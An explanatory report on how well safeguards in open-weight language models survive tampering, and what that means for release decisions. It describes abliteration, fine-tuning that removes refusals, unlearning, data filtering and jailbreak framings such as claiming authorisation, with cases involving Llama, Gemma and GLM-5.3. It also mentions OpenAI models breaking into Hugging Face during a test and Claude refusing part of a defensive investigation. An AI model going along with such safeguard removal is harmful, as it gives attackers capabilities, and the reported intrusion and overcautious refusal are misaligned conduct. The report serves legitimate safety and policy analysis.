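# Tamper resistance in decisions to release open-weight AI models

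## What does it mean for a safeguard to resist tampering?

Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard in an AI model still works after someone with a copy of the model has tried to remove it with a stated amount of effort. The subject comes up mainly with open-weight models. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, consists of billions of numbers called weights (or parameters), which determine what text the model produces for a given input. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly adjusting them to fit enormous quantities of text. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and the weights alone are enough to run the model and alter it. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most of these releases leave out the training data and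 the training process.

Models trained on broad data learn things that can help people do harm, such as how to write malicious software or handle dangerous microbes. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving that help. A developer who publishes a model's weights knows that some users will try to remove its safeguards. Developers, researchers and governments disagree about how well the safeguards would hold up and how much this should count in the decision to publish.

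### What a developer controls, and gives up

When a company runs a model on its own servers, users have no access to the weights. They send requests through an application programming interface (API), and the company can check who its customers are, filter inputs and outputs, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. It can also change the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version.

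None of these controls works on a copy running on somebody else's computer. The developer cannot see how the copy is used, cut off its user or make that user install a corrected version. The only safeguards left are those the developer built into the weights before publishing them.

Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Customers have used these services to override safeguards even though they didn't have the weights, but the company can still watch for this and withdraw access.

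### Where a safeguard sits

The easiest safeguard to remove is one outside the model. Hosted services commonly use separate programs to filter requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. Someone running downloaded weights can start the model without these filters, and without changing any weights, so the filters offer no resistance to a person who has decided to misuse the model. Tse and colleagues still see some value in publishing filters with a model because they help prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give other developers something to build on.

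After the main training, the developer trains the model further to decline dangerous requests. These trained refusals are stored in the weights, so every copy of the model has them. The further training mostly changes how the model responds and leaves much of its knowledge in place, so an attacker can target the tendency to refuse without supplying any dangerous knowledge. The attacker can fine-tune the model on examples of compliance or use abliteration, an edit to the weights that suppresses the tendency to refuse. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes refusals as shallow. It cites, among other evidence, research that traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity, which an attacker can find and remove. Removing refusals takes little effort, often no more than a few steps of fine-tuning.

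A third approach is to make sure the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. A developer can try to remove it after training through unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge or abilities, or leave the dangerous material out of the training data from the start, which is called pretraining data filtering. Unlearning often hides knowledge without erasing it, and an attacker who has the weights can then bring it back with a modest amount of fine-tuning. If the data was filtered, the attacker has to find the missing material and teach it to the model, which government-backed research has found considerably harder.

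Filtering also has limits. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built models that lacked knowledge of biological threats. Casper and colleagues recount that such a model could still answer questions about those threats when a user supplied a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. This attack doesn't change the weights. It is harder than asking an unfiltered model, since the attacker must already have the right document, but a model connected to a search tool might find the document by itself. To the knowledge of Casper and colleagues, nobody has directly tested in large models whether a model ignorant of a field would search as well as a knowledgeable one. Filtering is also hard to apply where harmful and useful knowledge are closely intertwined, as in computer security, where defenders need to understand attacks.

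Tampering here means defeating a safeguard by changing a model's weights or internal workings after release. Researchers have studied fine-tuning most, but an attacker can also prune a model (delete some of its weights), merge it with another model, or steer it by altering its internal signals while it runs. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper on attacks that involve no training, argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete notion of tamper resistance, because a person who runs the model at home may get past a safeguard with fewer resources by manipulating prompts or internal signals. A developer who tests only against fine-tuning does not measure how well a safeguard resists these other attacks.

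People can also weaken safeguards by accident. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model on harmless customer-service transcripts may weaken its refusals. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) treats this as an average-case safety problem, separate from the worst-case security problem of stopping any adversary from removing the safeguard. A safeguard that does well in the average case could still do badly in the worst case. Release decisions depend mostly on the worst case, because a single capable adversary may be enough to cause severe harm.

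### Resistance to how much effort?

Casper and colleagues state that people can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that the practical aim is to make doing so sufficiently onerous. An attacker who can afford to train a comparable model from scratch has no need to tamper with someone else's. Tamper resistance therefore concerns attackers whose resources range from nothing up to what they would need to train such a model alone.

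Several research groups were already trying to make safeguards survive fine-tuning when *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. The aim was a safeguard that would withstand a wide range of attacks, including hundreds of steps of fine-tuning (a step is one round of adjustment to the weights), while the model stayed useful for everything else. TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard, such as the unlearning of knowledge related to weapons. A program then fine-tunes the model for 64 steps as an attacker would, measures how much the safeguard has weakened, and adjusts the starting weights so that the same attack would achieve less. This cycle repeats hundreds of times with varied attacks, and a second term in the calculation penalises any loss of ordinary ability. The team tested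 a protected version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion parameters against 26 fine-tuning attacks. After these attacks, its average score on a multiple-choice test of biosecurity knowledge was 35.2%, compared with 70.5% for the unprotected model and 25% for guessing. However, scores on general knowledge fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three subjects the team restricted, and Qi and colleagues found within months that small changes to the attacks could defeat the protection.

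The TAR paper's definition is useful whatever one thinks of its method. Here θ stands for the weights of the protected model, S(θ) for a score of how safe the model is, and a(θ) for the weights that result from an attack a. Tamirisa and colleagues call a safeguard tamper-resistant if S(a(θ)) stays high across a broad range of strong attacks, each within a limited computing budget. They add that the model's general ability must stay high too. Without this condition, overwriting the weights with random noise would qualify, because an attacker could recover nothing, even though the model would be useless.

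An average over many attacks can hide the one that works. An attacker is free to choose the best method available, so for the worst-case problem the more relevant quantity is the lowest value of S(a(θ)) over all attacks within some budget B. Nobody can try every attack, so in practice any test gives only an optimistic estimate of this minimum, and the estimate is meaningless unless B is specified.

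Researchers usually report an attacker's budget in training steps, but the work in a step depends on how many examples the attacker uses at once. Two of the attacks that Qi and colleagues reused from the TAR study both run for 1,000 steps and differ only in that one uses 32 examples per step and the other 64, so the second processes twice as much data. Two safeguards that each "resist 1,000 steps" may therefore not be comparable. A budget could also refer to the amount of text, computing time, money, or the attacker's skill.

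Qi and colleagues point to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert attacker with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or explosives, but a buyer can still use it to plan security, for example by choosing an alarm that brings a guard within ten minutes. A developer or regulator can't plan as precisely around a safeguard described only as "tamper-resistant", with no attacker, tools or time specified.

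O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering made models resist up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). They question whether this is enough, because anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the computers, code and expertise to run several thousand more at very little extra cost. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack lasting thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. If they are right, the number of steps is a poor guide to how many people a safeguard would stop. Suitable training data may be harder to obtain, though Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much this limits attackers.

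How well a safeguard resists tampering depends on the attacker. Suppose a developer filters specialist virology out of a model's training data and also trains the model to refuse questions on the subject. A hobbyist rents one graphics processor, downloads a public fine-tuning script and removes the refusals by training the model on a few hundred examples of compliance. The filtering still holds, because the hobbyist has not supplied the missing knowledge and the model's answers about viruses are vague or wrong. A funded team overcomes the same filtering by training the model at length on thousands of specialist papers and having virologists check the results until the answers are good.

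The two attackers are also linked. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors whose means are comparable to those of a model developer. They stress that the interaction between these groups matters more than any group alone, since a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to download. A safeguard therefore holds against hobbyists only until somebody more capable removes it and shares the modified model. A model's size can partly limit this. *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*, from ilsoftware.it, reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, has about 744 billion parameters and that even its compressed versions need substantial hardware. Few hobbyists could run such a model at home.

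### The choices before release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to AI systems: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API access, downloadable, and fully open. For the durability of safeguards, the relevant choice is whether to keep the weights closed or release them, either at once or in stages. A developer could also release a deliberately weakened model.

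Durability matters least when a company keeps the weights closed, because the company can still use filters and suspend accounts. Durability matters somewhat more if customers can fine-tune the hosted model.

In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps. Thinking Machines describes a path from API access for a limited group, through monitored general access, to open weights, with hosted fine-tuning as a possible step just before the weights are released. The fine-tuning step is well suited to testing how durable the safeguards are, because outsiders train the model in ways the developer did not think of, and the developer can see how the safeguards hold up while it can still revoke access. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer running such a test would typically not want to restrict the training data, since restrictions would hide the misuse that is likely to follow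 once the weights are public.

GLM-5.3 is a recent example of a staged release. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, vetted security partners examined the model first, wider access and an API followed, and the weights came last. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Z.AI added two weeks of safety evaluation before publishing the weights in late August because the model had advanced computer security abilities. An evaluation like this can show how dangerous the model would be with its safeguards removed, and the delay can give defenders a head start. Neither makes a safeguard harder to remove unless the developer also changes the weights.

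Durability matters most when a developer releases a weakened model. The developer might filter the training data, apply unlearning, or withhold a part of the model that contains a dangerous ability, though researchers have so far demonstrated withholding only at small scale. In each case, the argument for release is that the published model cannot do what the full one can. If an attacker can restore the missing ability for a few hundred dollars, the developer has in effect released the full model.

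A developer who releases a model in full may be relying on its safeguards to last, or may have concluded that the model would be acceptable without them. Thinking Machines took the second approach with Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported the launch in July, when the weights were available for download. The company trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, compared them with existing open-weight models and judged that they added no material risk. This assessment did not depend on how durable the safeguards were, because the company assumed that the refusals would be removed.

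Tse and colleagues use the same reasoning in their framework. They recommend full release where the risk is broadly acceptable even for "uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned variants", and no release where a model crosses a red line. Durability matters mainly for the models in between, whose risk would be tolerable with working safeguards but might not be without them. For these they recommend staged or restricted access, and they warn that current evaluation methods can lead reviewers to overestimate a safeguard's durability.

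## How easily are safeguards removed once weights are public?

Trained refusals do not last long once a model's weights are public. In the cases that journalists and researchers reported in 2026, people removed the refusals within minutes or days, for a few thousand dollars at most. Nearly all of these cases involved abliteration (editing the weights to suppress refusals), so they have little bearing on models that lack dangerous knowledge.

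### Ten minutes with a free program

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, tested altered versions of models from Meta and Google. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times report, describes how journalists used a free program from GitHub to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3, a process called abliteration. This took under ten minutes and needed no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had declined, including one about the lethal dose of ricin. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about dispersing chlorine gas in a crowded indoor space, wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. Meta declined to comment. Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open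 models" and said that it evaluates its open models rigorously before launch.

The newspaper reported that the models answered, but it did not show that the answers would have helped anyone. Toxicologists have published estimates of ricin's lethal dose, for example, so a model that repeats one adds little. But the abuse stories are harmful in themselves, however capable the model is.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the program, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that users had downloaded those models 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These figures are his own, and the download count doesn't show how many people downloaded the models, since one person may download many versions.

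A separate count by NPR, reported in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, found over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open-weight models, compared with about 600 in 2024. The count includes models abliterated with any tool, but not models whose refusals were removed in other ways or copies shared elsewhere. Abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumber those altered by other methods, according to the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), an American research consortium. Some of the growth since 2024 presumably reflects the larger number of open-weight models available to alter, and many of the 6,000 are probably variants of the same few popular ones. Even so, a person who wants a model without refusals can now choose from thousands instead of altering one.

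Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that removing safeguards once took a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. His company sells safety testing, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, and a laptop at that price can run only fairly small models. But Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago made a similar point about skill to the Financial Times, and what the journalists did with Llama 3.3 in ten minutes supports them both.

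Much less is known about how people use the altered models, which run on private computers that the developer can't monitor. NPR's examples are anecdotes. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research the explosives needed to destroy a building. On a cybercrime forum, one user recommended Weidmann's program to another who wanted help with scam calls. Neither example shows that a model gave help that worked. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, worries less about the information altered models provide than about their encouraging an isolated person's violent plans. A model doesn't need great technical ability to do that. Altered models also have legitimate users, including security researchers and police who might simulate a terrorist attack.

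### Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3

Removing a model's refusals matters more when the model is capable of something dangerous. The best-documented case is GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) held back for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported at the launch on 14 August that the company planned to use the time to test and strengthen its controls. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, as saying that, to the best of their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. It also lists the protections Z.ai said it had added: systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks.

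Of these three, only the trained refusals are in the weights, so any lasting protection for the public version had to come from them.

In the model card that accompanies the weights on Hugging Face, Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains to further training on the base model it shares with its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Z.ai writes that the model's cyber capability developed "faster than we expected" during that training. On a benchmark of 869 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.3 solved 130 within the longer of two time limits, and GLM-5.2 solved 39. In early September the card gave no results from the safety evaluation, so it did not show what the delay had changed. By then, Hugging Face had counted about 410,000 downloads of the model in a month.

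Z.ai also published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the weights for any purpose if they keep the licence notice. The licence therefore allows someone to remove Flash's refusals and upload the result. The article contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

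The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to then and estimated that it was about four months behind the American frontier on an aggregate of cyber benchmarks (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Some of the American models in that comparison were available only to vetted users, so for someone who would not pass the vetting, GLM-5.3 was much closer to the best available model than the four-month estimate suggests.

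CAISI had already tested GLM-5.2 in July. NIST (2026) rated it as potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. NIST also noted that the tests covered only prompts, and that users who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards however robust they are. Good jailbreak scores are therefore little evidence of how well a model's safeguards will hold once its weights are public.

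### Anthropic's test of the safeguards

On 29 September Anthropic, the American developer of the closed Claude models, published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It examined how well GLM-5.3 could attack software and how well the model's safeguards held.

For the first part, they used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser into working exploits (programs that use a flaw to take control of software or access protected data). GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offers only to vetted users, succeeded in 56. On an internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 gained full control of a program's execution in 4% of 100 tasks, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. Both gaps are too small to say which model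 is better. The gap to earlier models is clearer, since GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had no successes on the internal benchmark. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* adds that two other popular open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also scored zero on that benchmark.

GLM-5.3 refused a direct malicious request. When the researchers presented the request as an authorised security exercise, the model engaged 64% of the time, and when they wrote the opening of its reasoning for it, 92% of the time. An abliterated copy, whose weights had been edited to suppress refusals, engaged in every case tested. The 64% and 92% results involved no change to the weights, so they show that GLM-5.3's refusals were already weak without tampering.

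Removing GLM-5.3's refusals took Anthropic's researchers about 2,200 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour), including testing. *Anthropic avverte sulle capacità di hacking di GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the cost at about $4,400 and reports Anthropic's estimate that an experienced team could do it for $1,200. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı* reports that the researchers had never worked with abliteration, the technique used to remove the refusals, so part of the cost presumably came from learning it.

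The altered model refused 2% to 12% of harmful requests on three benchmarks, where the original had refused over 90%. Press accounts give different figures, but they are probably compatible. Kumari reports about 3% and 2% on two of the benchmarks, while Tom's Hardware reports 14% for Flash and 6% for GLM-5.3, which is roughly the average of 2, 3 and 12. A disagreement over compute is harder to settle. Tom's Hardware attributes the 2,200 GPU-hours to the smaller Flash model, while the other two outlets attribute them to GLM-5.3 itself. If Tom's Hardware is right, altering the full model probably took more GPU-hours.

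Kumari also reports that the altered copy kept broadly similar general scientific abilities. This is only indirect evidence about its hacking ability, because a model could keep its knowledge of science and still get worse at building exploits. A large loss of hacking ability would be surprising, though, because abliteration targets refusals.

Several developers had done this before Anthropic, releasing modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. For a release decision, the availability of these versions probably matters more than the $4,400 cost, which only the maker of an altered copy has to pay.

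### Anthropic's interest and Z.ai's reply

Anthropic competes with Z.ai. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic is considering a stock-market flotation, and speculates that the report may reflect resentment among closed developers who are losing customers to cheaper open-weight models. This suspicion is reasonable, but it applies more to some of the evidence than to the rest. The refusal rates, the removal cost and the comparison with Claude rest on Anthropic's own testing. However, CAISI reached a broadly similar view of the model's abilities, and other people have made altered versions of the model.

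The comparison with Claude needs the most caution. Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models, but users cannot attempt abliteration on Claude because outsiders cannot edit its weights. Tom's Hardware notes that GLM-5.3 as released refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did. With abliteration, then, the difference seems to come mainly from who holds the weights, and it does not prove that Anthropic trained sturdier refusals. Anthropic's description of GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards" also goes further than its own figures support, since the model had a refusal rate above 90% before anyone altered it, although those refusals were easy to remove.

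Z.ai replied within hours. Li Zixuan, who runs the company's global operations, wrote on X that businesses widely use its models to defend themselves against cyberattacks, and that GLM-5.3 had already helped defend 389 open-source projects and had found 4,249 vulnerabilities. The figures are the company's own. His reply did not address Anthropic's point, since a model can be useful to defenders even if its refusals are easy to remove.

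At least one concrete case supports Li's argument. In July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate and contain the intrusion because Claude's safeguards had led it to refuse part of the work. Anthropic accepts that these abilities also help defenders. It proposes that governments independently test sufficiently capable models and that developers put safeguards around them.

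### An unaltered model that did not refuse

A month later, a test by the AI security firm Irregular suggested that an attacker might not need to remove a model's safeguards. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on 30 October that Irregular had run the official version of GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated cyberattacks, each requiring a chain of dependent steps. The model refused none of them. It completed three at least once, moving between machines and repairing its own tools, which was the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the two sets of scenarios were not identical.

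This result probably differs from the refusal rate above 90% because the two tests asked for different things. Anthropic's refusal benchmarks consist of harmful requests, while Irregular gave the model technical objectives inside a simulated network, where an attack looks much like the work of a professional security tester. This explanation would also fit the 64% engagement Anthropic got by claiming authorisation. If so, GLM-5.3's refusals gave less protection to begin with than the cost of removing them suggests, at least against someone who can describe an attack as a test.

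Irregular's work also gives a reason to be careful with scores for hacking ability. In separate tests, the firm planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined, sometimes by providing an early clue and sometimes by supporting a finding the model had already made. A model that remembers the original code has an advantage it would not have with unfamiliar software. This caveat does not obviously apply to the three completed attack scenarios, which tested something else.

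### What an altered copy is worth to an attacker

Tom's Hardware is sceptical of Anthropic's report largely because so large a model is expensive to run. It estimates that running GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes about eight Nvidia H200 processors, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or about $30 an hour to rent. At 100 tokens per second, generating 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. By this reasoning, the running cost may be the biggest hurdle for a malicious user.

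The estimate seems to understate the memory the full model needs and probably overstates the cost of running it. Tom's Hardware says the weights need 306 gigabytes of memory, but a model with about 750 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 750 gigabytes. The lower figure seems to belong to Flash. The $8,422 figure is based on a machine writing every token for one user, one after another. Rented processors usually handle several requests at once, and much of what a hacking agent processes is text it reads, which takes less time per token than text it writes.

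Anthropic reports a far lower cost for one job, in which a researcher gave Flash public information about two known flaws and the model chained them into a working exploit. The job took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40. That sum assumes Z.ai's prices for its hosted service, which an attacker running a private altered copy would not get. A comparable job on rented hardware would probably cost between $20 and several thousand dollars. A criminal group that expects to make money from an attack could treat such sums as a business expense.

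Even an affordable model that complies with harmful requests may not provide uplift, meaning an increase in what a person can do. Researchers could measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't, but neither the Financial Times nor Anthropic did this. The evidence is better for hacking than for weapons, because a tester can check whether an exploit works. But in Anthropic's experiments, professional security researchers directed GLM-5.3 in isolated environments with no defenders trying to stop them. A novice attacking a monitored company network might get far less from the same model. It is also unclear how much GLM-5.3 added to what attackers could already do with other models.

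The refusals also have some effect on anyone who leaves them in place. GLM-5.3 refused the plainly malicious request in Anthropic's test, and it would also refuse a person acting on impulse or the staff of a company that installs the official version. Nobody has published figures on how many GLM-5.3 users run the official version and how many have switched to an altered one. The refusals probably stop mostly people who don't know that altered copies exist, can't run them, or don't want the answer badly enough to look for an altered copy.

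## What changes when a release cannot be taken back?

A developer can fix a hosted model's safeguard for every user at once. With a published model, the developer can only offer a corrected version, which businesses that have built products on the original may never install. Those businesses inherit the original's flaws, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report*.

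Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that the work done before release matters more because a release cannot be taken back. But testers can try only the attacks they know or can think of. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe.

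### Attacks nobody has invented yet

A published model's safeguard has to withstand every attack anyone finds for as long as copies of the model remain useful, whereas a hosted model's safeguard only has to withstand today's attacks, provided the company responds quickly to new ones.

It is hard for a safeguard to keep working for years. Suppose, for illustration, that each year brings a 30% chance that somebody finds an attack that defeats it, and that the years are independent. The safeguard then has about a 34% chance (0.7³) of surviving three years and about a 17% chance of surviving five. For a 90% chance of lasting three years, the yearly risk could be no more than about 3.5%.

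Now suppose a hosted model faces new attacks at the same rate, and the company takes a month to fix each one. Over three years, the hosted model's safeguard would be broken for an average of about one month, compared with about 14 months for the published model's safeguard, which never recovers from the first successful attack.

Nobody has measured the yearly risk for a real safeguard. The calculation is too generous for ordinary trained refusals, since attackers already know how to remove them. It applies better to stronger measures such as pretraining data filtering, where the known attacks take more work. Even these measures can fail without a new attack, because computing gets cheaper. If retraining a filtered model costs too much for most attackers at release, they may be able to afford it two years later.

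Cheaper computing and better tools also increase what an altered model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as refining it for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power on each answer. Anyone with the published weights can apply techniques invented after the developer tested the model, so a test before release may understate how dangerous the model will become.

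### The value of waiting

Economists studied a similar problem in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974) analyze decisions that destroy something for good. Clearing an ancient forest is permanent, but an owner who waits can still clear it later. If the forest's value will become clearer in the meantime, waiting has a value of its own, because the owner can act on what they learn. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines the term as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

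Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, set out the reasoning with two periods, and it carries over to publishing weights. Let B be the benefit of having the model public during the first year. After that year, the safeguard holds with probability p, in which case publication brings a further benefit G, or it fails and publication causes a loss L. The two choices are then worth:

- publish now: B + pG − (1 − p)L
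- wait a year, then publish only if the safeguard has held: pG

Waiting is better when the expected loss it avoids, (1 − p)L, is larger than the benefit it gives up, B. With the illustrative values B = 10, G = 40, L = 100 and p = 0.8, publishing now is worth 10 + 32 − 20 = 22, and waiting is worth 32. A developer who compared publishing now only with never publishing, which is worth nothing, would go ahead even though waiting is worth more.

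Irreversibility doesn't always favour waiting. If the first year's benefit were 25 instead of 10, publishing now would be worth 37 and be the better choice. Fisher and Hanemann stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed people should avoid every irreversible action.

The example also assumes that a year is enough to find out whether the safeguard works. If testing would expose only half of the safeguards that will fail, waiting would be worth 22, the same as publishing now. The OECD says more generally that delay gains nothing if it cannot reduce the uncertainty. Developers who argue for waiting should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn.

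Some things can be learned only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of offshore oil, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether a field is worth developing. They accept that this strengthens the case for some development, though they think separate research can usually supply the information. Researchers can also attack a model's safeguards privately and learn about new attacks from models that are already public, but they cannot fully reproduce the effort of thousands of strangers with different aims. A developer might learn some of what those strangers would reveal by publishing a smaller model with the same safeguard, or by first letting customers fine-tune the full model on the developer's own servers, as Thinking Machines proposes.

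### What a delay costs

The benefits lost to a delay extend well beyond the developer. Bengio and colleagues mention adapting models to minority languages and medical note-taking, and running them on private computers so that sensitive data stays on site. People with little money lose most because they cannot train a comparable model themselves.

Defenders can lose access too. After the July break-in, hosted models refused part of the work, but Hugging Face could still use GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Hugging Face also kept this evidence from outside companies by running the model on its own machines. Without a capable open-weight model, the investigation would probably have been slower. But Commey also points out that organisations could keep a vetted model on their own machines for emergencies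 without anyone publishing it.

A rival may also release a similar model during the delay. Commey cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, in which leading open-weight models matched the computer security abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In the institute's 2025 tests, the gap was six to ten months. The trend is uncertain because the newer evidence for longer attacks comes from only a handful of simulated networks. If the gap is that short, a company that withholds a leading model for a year may give up the benefits of release for the second half of that year while attackers use another developer's model. The risk that the company's own release would then add is called marginal risk.

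Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD makes this point about climate policy, where postponing action avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. In computer security, if a developer withholds a model, attackers might use a rival's model to break into systems that defenders would have repaired with the withheld one.

### Who does withholding delay?

Commey's paper combines these costs and benefits in a mathematical model. In the model, a laboratory already has an AI system useful for both attack and defence. A planner concerned with society as a whole compares four policies: keeping the system behind a controlled service, giving it to selected defenders before publishing the weights, publishing at once with safeguards, and publishing at once with minimal restrictions.

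While a laboratory withholds its system, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign release. Defenders can look for a substitute too, but many have less money and fewer ways to get one. Opportunistic attackers have almost no way to get one, and there are more of them when access is easy.

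Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find a substitute at a constant rate, with baselines of λ_S = 0.95 per year for adversaries and λ_D = 0.70 per year for defenders. The average wait is one divided by the rate, or about 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders.

The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. Publication gives everyone the system immediately, so the capability it adds for a group at time t is q × e^(−λt), where q measures how useful the system is to that group. With the baseline rates and equal usefulness, publication adds 0.39q for sophisticated adversaries after one year and 0.50q for defenders, because more defenders would otherwise still lack a substitute. The paper's main result is that withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage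 in access over defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster (λ_S > λ_D). If defenders find substitutes faster, withholding gives them the advantage instead.

It doesn't follow that publication is better. Opportunistic attackers gain nearly the full q, and nobody can recall the weights. Commey therefore scores each policy by its welfare:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

The integral runs from the moment of decision into the indefinite future. The benefit of access is b, and H is the harm, which rises as sophisticated adversaries gain on defenders and as opportunistic misuse increases. The discount rate ρ gives less weight to later years. I is a one-time loss, which for published weights reflects that nobody can recall them.

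In the model, Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries remove safeguards completely. In the baseline, safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the system's usefulness to defenders by 13%. A removable safeguard can therefore still be worth having if it deters enough misuse to outweigh the obstacles it creates for legitimate work.

Giving defenders early access creates a head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do this at a rate μ and the early-access period lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

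μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

At the baseline value of μ (2.5), defenders take about five months on average, and a one-year period succeeds about 70% of the time. A two-week period, the length of Z.ai's delay in releasing the GLM-5.3 weights, succeeds about 9% of the time. In one of Commey's examples, defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and adversaries find substitutes quickly (λ_S = 4). A one-year period then succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it makes almost no difference.

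Commey calculated each policy's welfare score with the baseline values, then varied 13 of the inputs across 2,048 combinations. A score closer to zero is better.

| Policy | Baseline welfare | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, public weights later | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Public weights at once, with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
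| Public weights at once, minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

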